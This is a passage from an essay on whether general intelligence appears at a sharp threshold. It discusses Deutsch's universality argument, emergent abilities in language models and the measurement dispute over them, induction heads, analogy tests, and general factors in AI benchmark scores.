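Neither Ruthenis nor Deutsch expects an all-or-nothing change in the mind to produce results at once. Ruthenis allows that the mechanism might start out weak, with little influence over the rest of the system, and notes that modern humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built civilisations. Deutsch thinks people were capable of creative thought for hundreds of thousands of years while their technology hardly changed. In his account, creativity evolved because it helped people learn from one another, and their societies then suppressed new ideas.

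### What universality leaves out

A universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain has. One participant in the discussion of Deutsch's book concludes that there is "no jump to universality because there is no jump to infinity". Another replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it, for example by writing things down. This is a fair answer about memory, since a person with a notebook resembles a Turing machine with the notebook as its tape.

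Speed is a bigger problem. Suppose a computer looks for the shortest route through 30 cities by checking every route. At a billion routes per second, the search would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe. With a better method, the same computer finds the answer in less than a second. The computer is universal in both cases, so universality can't explain why only one of the programs is useful.

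Pencil and paper have the same limitation. A language model with a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) performs about two billion multiplications and additions to produce one short word. Someone doing one per second by hand, without sleeping, would need about 63 years. They could carry out the computation in principle, but they couldn't hold a conversation this way.

They might also finish without understanding the word. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, without knowing what any of the symbols mean. A participant in the forum discussion gives the example of a child at nursery school, who could learn each operation in a proof about semiconductors but would have no idea why anyone would do them, and couldn't work them out again after forgetting them.

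Deutsch also distinguishes computing from understanding, which is why he needs his fourth premise. The proofs about computers don't support that premise, so it depends on his reply to Rees. But something could have an explanation that isn't supernatural and that humans will still never reach, because their memories are too small or because they never hit on the right way of thinking. Deutsch could say that technology might change the brain so that we could understand it. By that standard, though, a chimpanzee can understand quantum theory too. He told Patel that an ape could probably run a human mind if someone rewired its brain neuron by neuron.

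### How low the threshold is

Rule 110 shows that a universal system can be extremely simple. In a comment on Ruthenis's post, cfoster0 argues that the same may be true of minds. On this view, to be universal a system needs only some memory and a finite set of rules for using it. Many animals and old computer programs already have both, so they lack only more memory, better methods and more knowledge, none of which has a single threshold.

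A thought experiment supports the view that an animal could carry out universal computation without having general intelligence. In 1996, Yurii Rogozhin described a universal Turing machine with four internal states and six symbols, so its instructions fit in a table of at most 24 entries. Each entry specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Baboons have learned to respond correctly to thousands of pictures. If one also learned these 24 responses, and had a token to mark the current state and an endless supply of symbols, it could in principle carry out any computation, but nobody would expect it to learn physics.

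Ruthenis replied that universality is necessary but not sufficient. A general mind also needs a planner that can use whatever concepts it forms, and he thinks animals instead learn from experience what a thing is and what to do about it at the same time. An animal that tries a new fruit, for example, learns how to recognise the fruit and whether to eat it again. He added that if a simple general method worked well by itself, programmers would have discovered it last century.

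cfoster0 answered that animals also plan with concepts they have learned, and that a person can learn a game from a description only because language lets someone else describe it. Researchers have also combined universal computation with planning. A theoretical agent called AIXI considers every possible program that could explain what it observes, and then chooses the action with the best expected result. It is as general as a planner could be, but practical approximations to it have not brought a great leap in ability. A general method can be easy to write down and still be useless without good knowledge of the problem.

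Ruthenis granted that animals might have the general mechanism but poorer knowledge for it to use. He still thought language and culture required something other species lack, because otherwise more of them would have developed elaborate cultures. But a larger memory or a better ability to imitate others could also explain that difference.

Another commenter accepted that universality is all or nothing but still expected no jump. The commenter argued that the complexity and generality of what a system learns could rise steadily until the system becomes universal, with little visible change at that point. Ruthenis expected a sharp change because a universal system could build new concepts out of its own earlier ones. The commenter replied that AI development already contains similar feedback loops, since better AI helps researchers build better AI, and that the new loop need not be more powerful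 than the old ones.

### What separates humans from chimpanzees in practice

Being able to represent anything in principle therefore does not distinguish humans from chimpanzees. Deutsch would say that humans have a program for creating explanations and chimpanzees do not. He argues that nobody can copy a complicated new behaviour, such as lighting a fire, without understanding what each step is for, so human ancestors must have had this program long before modern humans appeared.

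The cassava cooks and the children who copy useless steps are evidence against his view. People usually have some idea of what a whole procedure is for, but they can learn many of its steps without an explanation.

Notes and diagrams add a great deal to human thought, but they depend on earlier inventions. Someone doing long multiplication on paper uses written numerals and a method that other people worked out over centuries. A chimpanzee with a pencil gets no such benefit, and a person who has never learned to write gets little. How much paper helps depends on what a mind can later do with its notes, and that ability can vary by degree.

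### What could count as evidence

When cfoster0 asked what the world would look like if no all-or-nothing property existed, Ruthenis predicted that animals would do things people could not understand, such as an octopus reaching its goals by a sequence of actions nobody could explain, and that much of nature would be permanently baffling. He sees neither, and takes this as evidence that human understanding is general.

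This evidence is weak. Animals and nature did baffle people for most of history, and explanations accumulated gradually as people pooled what they knew. We also have no independent list of everything there is to understand, so we can't check how much we have missed. An idea that no human could have would not appear on our list of unsolved problems.

Patel asked Deutsch what could disprove his claim that all interesting problems are soluble. Deutsch said no experiment could, because the claim is a philosophical theory. His view of animals is also hard to refute. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle to open the door, apparently without having seen another cat do it. Deutsch attributed this to a very sophisticated inherited program. When Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults had scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, Deutsch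 blamed culture and motivation rather than any limit in their brains. Either explanation may be right, but together they let Deutsch keep his theory even when an animal does something clever or a person struggles.

According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Deutsch about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch said that such a model would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. But it would not show that general intelligence is all or nothing, because a system that had improved in small steps could do the same.

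Ruthenis doubts that any test of behaviour could find the threshold in time. He thinks a weak general mechanism would be almost impossible to distinguish from a large store of learned patterns, and that an AI able to invent a new science would already be too dangerous to test. A commenter suggested removing a field, such as computational complexity theory, from a model's training data, then giving it the problems that led people to create the field. In reply to a similar idea, Ruthenis said that a model might succeed by combining distant pieces of existing knowledge, while many humans, who do have general intelligence, would fail.

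A better test would compare many systems on invented subjects, with as much time and space for notes as they could use. If generality is all or nothing, some systems should make no progress on most subjects however long they work, and the rest should eventually master nearly all of them. If generality is a matter of degree, many systems should fall in between, and extra time should help each of them to a different extent. Researchers could also look inside a system for a part whose removal leaves practised skills intact but prevents learning in every new domain. Neither Deutsch nor Ruthenis has offered evidence of either kind.

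## Sudden gains in neural networks

Researchers can look for thresholds more directly in neural networks than in children or fossils. They can train the same design at many sizes, save copies during training, give every copy the same tests and inspect what has changed inside it.

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its *loss* is low when it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. A probability of 11% gives a loss of about 2.2, and 37% gives a loss of about 1. The average loss falls smoothly and predictably as developers make models larger and train them on more text, but scores on particular tests can change much less regularly.

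### Abilities that appear only in larger models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Scores stay close to random guessing over a range of sizes, then rise well above it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, for example, could hardly do three-digit arithmetic. The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, required a far larger model. GPT-3 still scored at chance with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the design was at fault. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design.

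These results show that a flat score is a poor guide to how a larger model will perform, but they don't show that anything abrupt happens inside the model. On six tests, Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it was already falling among small models whose scores were still flat.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The last step is a 13-fold increase in size with no model in between, so these figures don't show how steep the rise was.

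### The scoring dispute

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers create many of these jumps by scoring answers as all or nothing. A sum is marked correct only if every digit is right, just as a task with many steps succeeds only if every step does. If a model's chance of getting each digit of a three-digit answer right is the same and independent of the others, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting 22%, 43% and 93% of the digits right.

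Multiple-choice questions have a similar effect. A model gets no credit while it scores a wrong option slightly above the right one, and full credit once the right option scores highest. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly but the test records only whether it has passed a cut-off.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3. When they counted how many tokens in each answer needed correcting, arithmetic scores improved fairly steadily instead of jumping. When they set many more problems, even the smallest models got a few right. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two measures, multiple choice and exact match. That figure would be less striking if most of the tests used those measures anyway. They then produced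 artificial jumps in image networks by counting only the images that a network reconstructed to within a chosen error.

The paper allows that some emergent abilities may be real. Schaeffer went further in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying there was no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, many emergent abilities are threshold effects of how answers are scored. The jump still matters to users, because a sum with a wrong digit is usually useless. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. The scoring argument explains how gradual improvement can produce a sudden gain in useful answers, but it doesn't show that no such gain occurred.

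### Jumps that survive better scoring

Some jumps remain when researchers give partial credit, but this does not always make a measure smooth. Berti and colleagues cite a sudden improvement in French-to-English translation measured by BLEU, a score that counts the short runs of words a translation shares with a reference version. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that BLEU is a sharp measure. Its basic form gives a translation zero if it shares no run of four words with the reference.

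Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They tracked the probability that models assigned to the correct answers in two sets of four-option exam questions. This probability stayed at chance for much of training and then began to rise, as accuracy did.

Another continuous measure, the Brier score, improved before accuracy did. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so a lower score is better. But until accuracy began to rise, the score was no better than the 0.75 a model gets by giving each option 25%. The models had become less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right. This could also explain why some of the jumps Schaeffer and colleagues studied disappeared when they switched to Brier scores.

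In a 2025 study by Gu and colleagues, reviewed by Berti and colleagues, models learned facts from invented biographies mixed into ordinary web text. The loss itself changed sharply at a certain model size, and also at a certain proportion of biographies.

Sun and Wang (2025), by contrast, analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests. But these models differed in design and training, so if each had jumped at a different size, the average would still have risen gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

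### The part played by chance

Researchers usually train only one large model of each size, so they can't tell whether another training run would have turned out differently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples.

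The smallest networks all failed. At three layers, some suddenly began to succeed, and at many larger sizes the results formed a high cluster and a low cluster. The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. As the networks grew further, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The task therefore required a real minimum network size, smaller than the size at which most networks succeeded.

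A researcher who trained one network of each size could easily mistake this gradual change for a threshold. Suppose the chance of success at five successive sizes is 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. About 29% of the time, the results will switch just once from failure to success, at a size that depends on luck.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 versions of the model with part of it replaced by random values, then trained them further on news mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the text, most versions scored close to zero. At 10% the versions split into two clusters, and above 20% all scored around chance or better. Random guessing would have earned 25%, so the versions near zero were failing to give valid answers, and part of the jump came from learning the format of the test.

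In another experiment, networks learned to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. Two rules fitted the training examples, one based on sentence structure and the other on word order. On test sentences where the rules gave different answers, most six-layer networks always followed the structural rule, while a few never did. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently. Networks with the same design, size and training data can therefore learn different rules by chance.

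### How well researchers can predict a jump

If an ability improves gradually while the score stays flat, measuring small models more carefully should give some warning. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has about a 90% chance of getting none right on a test of 100. Using more problems, or allowing several attempts at each one, can reveal that it is improving. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Snell and colleagues (2024), who found that an ability appeared in smaller models when they trained the models directly on the task, so its earlier absence did not prove that those models were too small to learn it.

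These methods work best when success is rare but measurable. Du and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from the scores of models with higher loss cannot predict every ability, because some scores show no sign of progress. Zhao and colleagues argue that when outcomes vary by chance, forecasters need to estimate how likely a training run is to succeed as well as how well a successful model will perform.

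### A mechanism for continuing patterns

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that the term "emergence" should be reserved for new mechanisms rather than jumps in scores. It calls for evidence that a network has reorganised itself in a way that allows a simpler description of how it works, much as engineers can predict how water flows from properties such as pressure without tracking each molecule.

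Researchers have proposed five possible signs of emergence: a new organisation as the system grows, an abrupt change of organisation, compressed internal representations, a new set of basic elements, and skills that carry over to other tasks. They do not require all five, so on their account emergence can be gradual. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, also treats novelty as the defining feature and notes that nobody has shown discontinuity to be necessary or sufficient. According to Berti and colleagues, most of the 137 abilities that Wei listed have not been tested against this stricter standard.

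*Induction heads*, one such mechanism that researchers have traced in detail, let a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Marta Kowalska" and later "Marta" again, an induction head makes "Kowalska" more likely to come next, even if the name never appeared in training. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, explains that this takes at least two *attention heads*, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. The first head marks each token with the one before it, so "Kowalska" is marked with "Marta". When "Marta" appears again, the second head finds the token with that mark and copies it.

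The second head needs the first one's output, so it has to be in a later layer, and a model with a single layer cannot build this mechanism. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models and found that all those with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed. Seeing more of a passage raised the probability a model gave to the next token by less than about 16% on average before the change, and by about 50% afterwards.

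This two-head mechanism is a difference in kind that arose through ordinary training. Researchers can say what it is and when it appeared, which is rare for theories of a human threshold. It is also fairly general, because the same two heads can continue a list of names, a line of code or the pattern ABAB.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) extends the point about layers to a retrieval task that models can solve only if they have enough layers. This is a real limit that a different scoring method would not remove. But harder problems need more layers, so a growing model would cross a series of thresholds.

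### Why the overall loss stays smooth

An abrupt change inside a model can be almost invisible in its loss, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose a new mechanism cuts the loss on one token in a thousand from 3 to 1. The overall loss falls by only 0.002. If a model learned a thousand such mechanisms at different times, its loss would fall by 2 in total, in steps too small to notice.

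Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a theory by Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) in which models learn many separate skills and can do a difficult task once they have all the skills it requires. A smooth loss curve is therefore consistent with either gradual growth in general ability or a long series of domain-specific transitions.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a possible sudden gain in a model with only 3.6 million parameters, trained on the works of Shakespeare to write one letter at a time. At one point in training, its output changed from fragments to recognisable words and several statistics of its vocabulary shifted together, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual. Scoring could account for some of the change, because a single wrong letter makes a whole word count as wrong. Still, the result shows that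 tests of particular skills can reveal changes that do not appear in the average loss.

### Whether different abilities jump together

A general threshold would require many abilities to jump at about the same point. The abilities that Wei and colleagues collected did not:

| Ability | Computation used in training (billion trillion operations) | Parameters | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | 0.089 | 40 million | LaMDA |
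| Recognising abusive comments | 13 | 7.1 billion | Gopher |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | 23 | 13 billion | GPT-3 |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | 310 | 175 billion | GPT-3 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | 310 | 175 billion | GPT-3 |
| Answering truthfully when a common belief is false | 500 | 280 billion | Gopher |
| Word in Context | 2,500 | 540 billion | PaLM |

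The last ability took about 28,000 times as much computation as the first. Without the first, which needed special training, the range is still about 190-fold.

Some of this scatter comes from differences between the models. PaLM beat chance on 14 tests with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA and GPT-3 remained near chance on the same tests with more than twice as many. Better training data may explain the difference. The table also puts every ability that GPT-3 gained between 13 and 175 billion parameters at 175 billion, because there was no model in between. Comparisons within GPT-3 are more reliable, and its jumps clearly did not coincide. It learned three-digit arithmetic by 13 billion parameters and longer sums by 175 billion, but never passed Word in Context.

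Du and colleagues found much closer agreement when they compared models by loss instead of size. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave twelve tests to copies saved during training. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On four tests, all three models scored at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

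The four tests that suggest a general threshold covered only two kinds of task, exam questions and school-level maths problems, each in English and Chinese. Scores on the other eight tests, which included reading comprehension and common sense, had improved from the start. On the four tests, progress began once the loss fell below 2.2, but scores then climbed gradually.

Loss is also much like age in studies of children, since two unrelated abilities can appear at the same loss if both take a similar amount of training. A shared loss value is evidence that overall progress in training matters more than model size alone, but it does not show that the abilities share a mechanism.

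A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in model size. Suppose a model's loss can never fall below 1.7, and the part above 1.7 shrinks by 7% each time the model doubles in size. Reducing the loss from 2.20 to 2.15 would then take a model nearly three times as large. Two abilities that seem to appear at the same loss could therefore appear at quite different model sizes. Wei's models also learned from different collections of text, and Du and colleagues warn that loss values from different collections are not directly comparable. For these reasons, the two studies do not contradict each other.

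Induction heads cannot explain the shared value either. Du and colleagues saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, so if induction heads formed on the schedule Olsson found, the first copy already had them. Yet smaller models in the same study still scored near chance on all four tests after as many as 500 billion tokens. A mechanism that helps with many kinds of text can therefore appear suddenly without the model gaining the more difficult abilities at the same time.

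A stronger test would change the training data for one domain and check whether abilities in other domains change too. Several results suggest that they may not. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities. Gu and colleagues moved a transition by changing the proportion of biographies, and Zhao and colleagues moved one by adding exam questions, but neither experiment tested whether unrelated abilities moved as well. If extra exam questions made models improve earlier at exams but not at maths problems, the shared value of 2.2 would be a coincidence of the training data. If models improved earlier at both, the two abilities would probably depend on something in common.

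## What followed when machines acquired language

If language was the threshold that separated humans from other apes, a machine that acquired language should have gained the other human abilities soon afterwards. Researchers can check this with language models, provided they score fluency and thought separately. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) call fluency *formal competence*, which means getting the form of a language right, for example by making verbs agree with their subjects. *Functional competence* means using language to get something done, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of the world and a sense of what other people think. They base the distinction partly on evidence from aphasia, and warn against assuming that anything that writes well must also think well.

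### How fair the test is

The first human speakers could learn only what their own group already knew. A language model learns grammar from text that also contains arithmetic lessons, legal arguments and computer programs. Krakauer and colleagues group these models with other systems that extract facts and rules from a complex environment. A model that reasons well may therefore have learned this from the content of that text rather than from its grammar.

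In other ways the models are at a disadvantage, because they have no experience of handling objects. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave GPT-3 a problem from a study in which children had to use things such as a cane and a cardboard tube to move gumballs to a bowl out of reach. GPT-3 mostly proposed elaborate procedures that made no mechanical sense. Yet it could explain how the problem matched a story about a genie moving jewels between bottles, so Webb and colleagues attributed the failure to a poor grasp of physics rather than of analogy.

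GPT-3 also had no lasting memory. Given a story about a general who split up his army to attack a fortress, it answered that a doctor could destroy a tumour with several weak rays from different directions. Once the story was no longer in its input, it went back to the answer it had given without it.

Models also need far more language than children do. A child may hear between 10 million and 100 million words by age ten. Mahowald and colleagues report that one model trained on a child-sized amount of text scored 86% on a grammar test, close to the human score of 89%. But *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) concludes that models trained on 100 million words or fewer do not consistently reach human level on any test of grammar. Children evidently have something that helps them learn language and that these models lack.

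The fairest tasks for testing a model need neither a body nor a lasting memory, such as sums and letter puzzles. For these tasks, the model has fluent language and has learned from a vast amount of human writing. If it still fails, language is not enough, even when combined with human culture.

### The order in which abilities arrived

| Ability | Approximate date | What developers changed |
|---|---|---|
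| Grammatical paragraphs | 2019 | A new network design, the transformer, and much more text |
| Short sums and analogies | 2020 to 2022 | Models over 100 times larger, then extra training on code and human ratings |
| Long reasoning | 2022 to 2025 | Writing out intermediate steps, then reinforcement learning |
| Hours of independent work on software | 2025 to 2026 | More reinforcement learning, and tools for running programs and editing files |

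Mahowald and colleagues illustrate the first step with continuations of "The meaning of life is". A network from 2011 produced phrases that did not fit together. In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 continued grammatically with "something simple that has nothing to do with who we are", but then added that people are just machines, which does not follow.

Long reasoning needed a different kind of training. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes models that developers train to write out reasoning before they answer. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its answer is right. A specialised system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, and language models reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

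The whole sequence took about seven years, which is very fast by the standards of human evolution. But the abilities were further apart than the dates suggest, because the models changed so much in that time. By an unofficial estimate, GPT-4 was about a thousand times larger than GPT-2, and developers had made many other changes too.

Two studies avoid most of this confusion by keeping the model's design the same and varying the amount of training text. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, tested models trained on between one million and 30 billion words. With 100 million words, a model came within nine percentage points of people at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, and 300 times as much text added only six points. Scores on most comprehension tests rose fastest after a billion words, and nearly all were still rising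 at 30 billion.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, tested ten copies of a single model, saved between 1 billion and 4 trillion tokens into its training. Its English grammar improved sharply at about 10 billion tokens, but its scores on school mathematics and science questions rose later. Its French and Chinese grammar also lagged, because most of its training text was in English. The model could tell properly nested brackets from faulty ones well before it mastered grammar. Some of the faulty strings were easy to spot because they contained two neighbouring brackets that can never occur together, but the result still fits the evidence from monkeys and crows that handling nested order requires much less than a full language.

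This looks like several transitions, some of them gradual. The different dates count heavily against the idea that everything else follows promptly from grammar, though they do not prove separate causes. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that language may not act as a threshold for AI, because AI systems had some language ability from the start. They think the missing piece could instead be long-term memory or the ability to keep learning.

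### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Analogy is a good test of symbol manipulation because it requires applying a relation to new material. *Darwin's mistake*, which Keith Holyoak co-wrote in 2008, argued that humans are the only living species that reasons about relations between relations. In 2022, Holyoak and his colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without being trained specifically to do so.

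To test GPT-3 on a puzzle it could not have seen before, Webb and colleagues invented one in which a number is missing from a grid, such as 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank. GPT-3 beat the average of 40 university students on every type of grid, though the best student got them all right. It also did better than students on letter puzzles such as "if *abcd* becomes *abce*, what does *ijkl* become?" But students were clearly better than GPT-3 at recognising that two stories about different things had the same pattern of causes.

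The letter puzzles drew the most criticism, because the alphabet appears in order all over the internet. In *Response*, Hodel and West (2023) found that GPT-3 did badly with a scrambled alphabet and larger steps between letters, while people still did well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved between two and twenty letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet and averaged 75%. The models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar, and GPT-4 averaged 45%. On the hardest puzzles, people and models both did badly with every alphabet.

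*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) attributes the models' errors to difficulty with counting. To find the letter two places after another in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to track positions in a list, which language models did poorly. When GPT-4 could write and run a program to find the positions, it did about as well as people, though it still had to work out the rule itself.

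When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in the number grids from its usual place at the end, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's scores rose from 72% to 77%. Counting does not explain GPT-4's drop. GPT-4 could identify where the blank was, so it had not simply misread the grid. It could evidently find the rule in one format and fail to use it in another.

Newer models have largely overcome the scrambled alphabet. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on the problems from the 2024 reply. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 97% on the harder set, on which people had averaged 51.5%. The other four ranged from 29.5% to 85%. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 63% overall but only 3% when it had to find and replace a letter that was out of sequence, so even within this narrow kind of puzzle, the abilities had not all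 developed together.

### Symbols that a network learned

Correct answers alone cannot show whether a model manipulates anything like symbols. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked inside Llama3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, as it completed patterns of arbitrary words. Given "lamp river lamp" and "stone green stone", it should continue "paper cloud" with "paper". The model completed such patterns correctly 95% of the time after two examples.

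They found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence:

1. In early layers, heads compare the words in each example and mark the last one by its role, here "same as the first", largely setting aside which word it is.
2. In middle layers, other heads use the sequence of roles to predict that the next word should also be "same as the first".
3. In later layers, a third group finds the word that has this role in the new example, which is "paper".

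To test this account, Yang and colleagues copied the activity of particular heads from one prompt into another in which the same words had different roles. The model's preferences shifted as the account predicted. When they disabled the most important heads, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling other heads had no such effect until almost all of them were disabled.

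Llama therefore keeps a role partly separate from the word that fills it, which is one of the features that Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli thought animals lacked. But the first two groups of heads still carry some information about the particular words, and the task is much simpler than most human reasoning. A closely related model, Llama-3.1 70B, still did worse on letter puzzles the more the alphabet changed, according to *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025). Having a mechanism for one simple kind of rule evidently does not make a model good at analogy in general.

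Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the same three stages in three much smaller models. In the smallest, Gemma 2-2B, the stages were already active after one example, when the model completed only 17% of "lamp river lamp" patterns correctly. After four examples, its accuracy across two kinds of pattern was 93%. Extra examples mostly strengthened the signal in the same heads instead of bringing in new ones. Wessel then copied activity from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one, and accuracy rose from 17% to 88%. A large jump in performance can therefore come from a stronger signal in an existing mechanism.

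These results are strong evidence against the view that a network needs a built-in symbol system, because the models learned the three stages while training on text. But Yang and colleagues also think the results support the older claim that abstract reasoning requires symbols of some kind, since the networks developed their own.

The network's design may still matter. A transformer has built-in ways of comparing items, and it separates the information used to find an item from the information it retrieves. Both features help it handle symbols, so a different kind of network might not have learned the same mechanism. The models also learned from text written by people who already used symbols, so the experiments do not show that a larger ape brain would develop such a mechanism without a similar source.

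### Whether language was enough

One reading of this history is that language was enough, given more training. The abilities in the table all appeared in networks that had first learned to predict text, and later training may have brought out what was already there. In a small example from Wessel's experiment, Gemma already had the heads needed to follow the "lamp river lamp" rule. Without examples of the rule, its accuracy was only 1%, but copied activity raised it to 56%.

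The other reading is that language was one ability among many and that each needed its own work. Mahowald and colleagues lean this way, arguing that predicting the next word teaches a model the form of a language but not necessarily how to use it. As evidence, they point out that developers stopped relying on size alone and began training models for particular behaviours or connecting them to other software. Long and colleagues' results also fit this reading, since five models that all write fluently differed enormously on the same letter puzzles.

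Much of the disagreement depends on what "language" means. If it means grammar, the second reading is clearly better, because models mastered grammar with relatively little text and remained poor at most other things. If it means everything people have written, the first reading is more plausible, but then much of the models' ability comes from accumulated human knowledge. That makes their success better evidence for the cultural explanation of human abilities than for one based on grammar.

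## Whether AI abilities advance together and at a steady rate

Fluent language models can differ enormously on one kind of letter puzzle, but across a wide range of tests, models that do well on one usually do well on the others. If AI had crossed a general threshold, we would expect both this correlation and a jump in the overall trend at the crossing.

### One dimension in the test scores

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different tests rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for tests of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and still 0.68 for tests of different kinds.

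Other researchers have calculated a general factor as psychologists do, but from the scores of AI models instead of people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses five tests of general knowledge, science, programming and maths, and cites a larger analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers newer and harder tests. Because the analyses use different numbers of tests, the last column gives the correlation that would produce each share if every pair of tests were equally correlated.

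| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share captured by one dimension | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 0.88 |
| Krakauer, adjusted for release date | 19 | 5 | 77% | 0.71 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 0.63 |
| Epoch AI | All with at least eight scores | At least 18 | About 50% | Just under 0.5 |

According to the *ADELE technical blog*, a 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues found three factors rather than one: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

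Krakauer also looked for specialised abilities beneath the general factor. After he removed that factor, most of the remaining correlations between the five tests were negative, with an average of −0.24. Arithmetic alone would make the average about −0.25, whatever the models are like. Subtracting what the tests have in common leaves each model with scores that add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. The two strongest positive correlations, between school maths and programming and between competition maths and science, are more informative.

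Krakauer's claim that the factor has weakened is also uncertain. On four tests, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models released after September 2024, when developers began to train models for long reasoning. But the later group had only four models, and by then the best models scored near full marks on several tests, which left little variation to correlate.

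As with animals, a general factor can reflect only the abilities that researchers test, and they test models unevenly. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) sorted 15,934 papers on language models into 14 domains. Language and reasoning each appeared in more than a fifth of the papers, while six domains appeared in fewer than 2%.

### What a larger training budget would do

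A developer with more money can train a larger model on more text of every kind. The larger model is then better at both law and arithmetic, even if the two abilities rely on no shared mechanism. A bigger training budget therefore raises unrelated abilities together, as age does in studies of children.

Suppose scores on every test have a correlation of 0.8 with training budget and are otherwise unrelated. Any two tests will then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. With twelve tests, one dimension accounts for 67% of the variation, almost exactly the share Ilić and Gignac found.

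Krakauer's adjustment for release date removes only part of this effect, because developers often release small models alongside large ones. A better test would compare models with equal budgets but different training.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers who improve it improve performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds.

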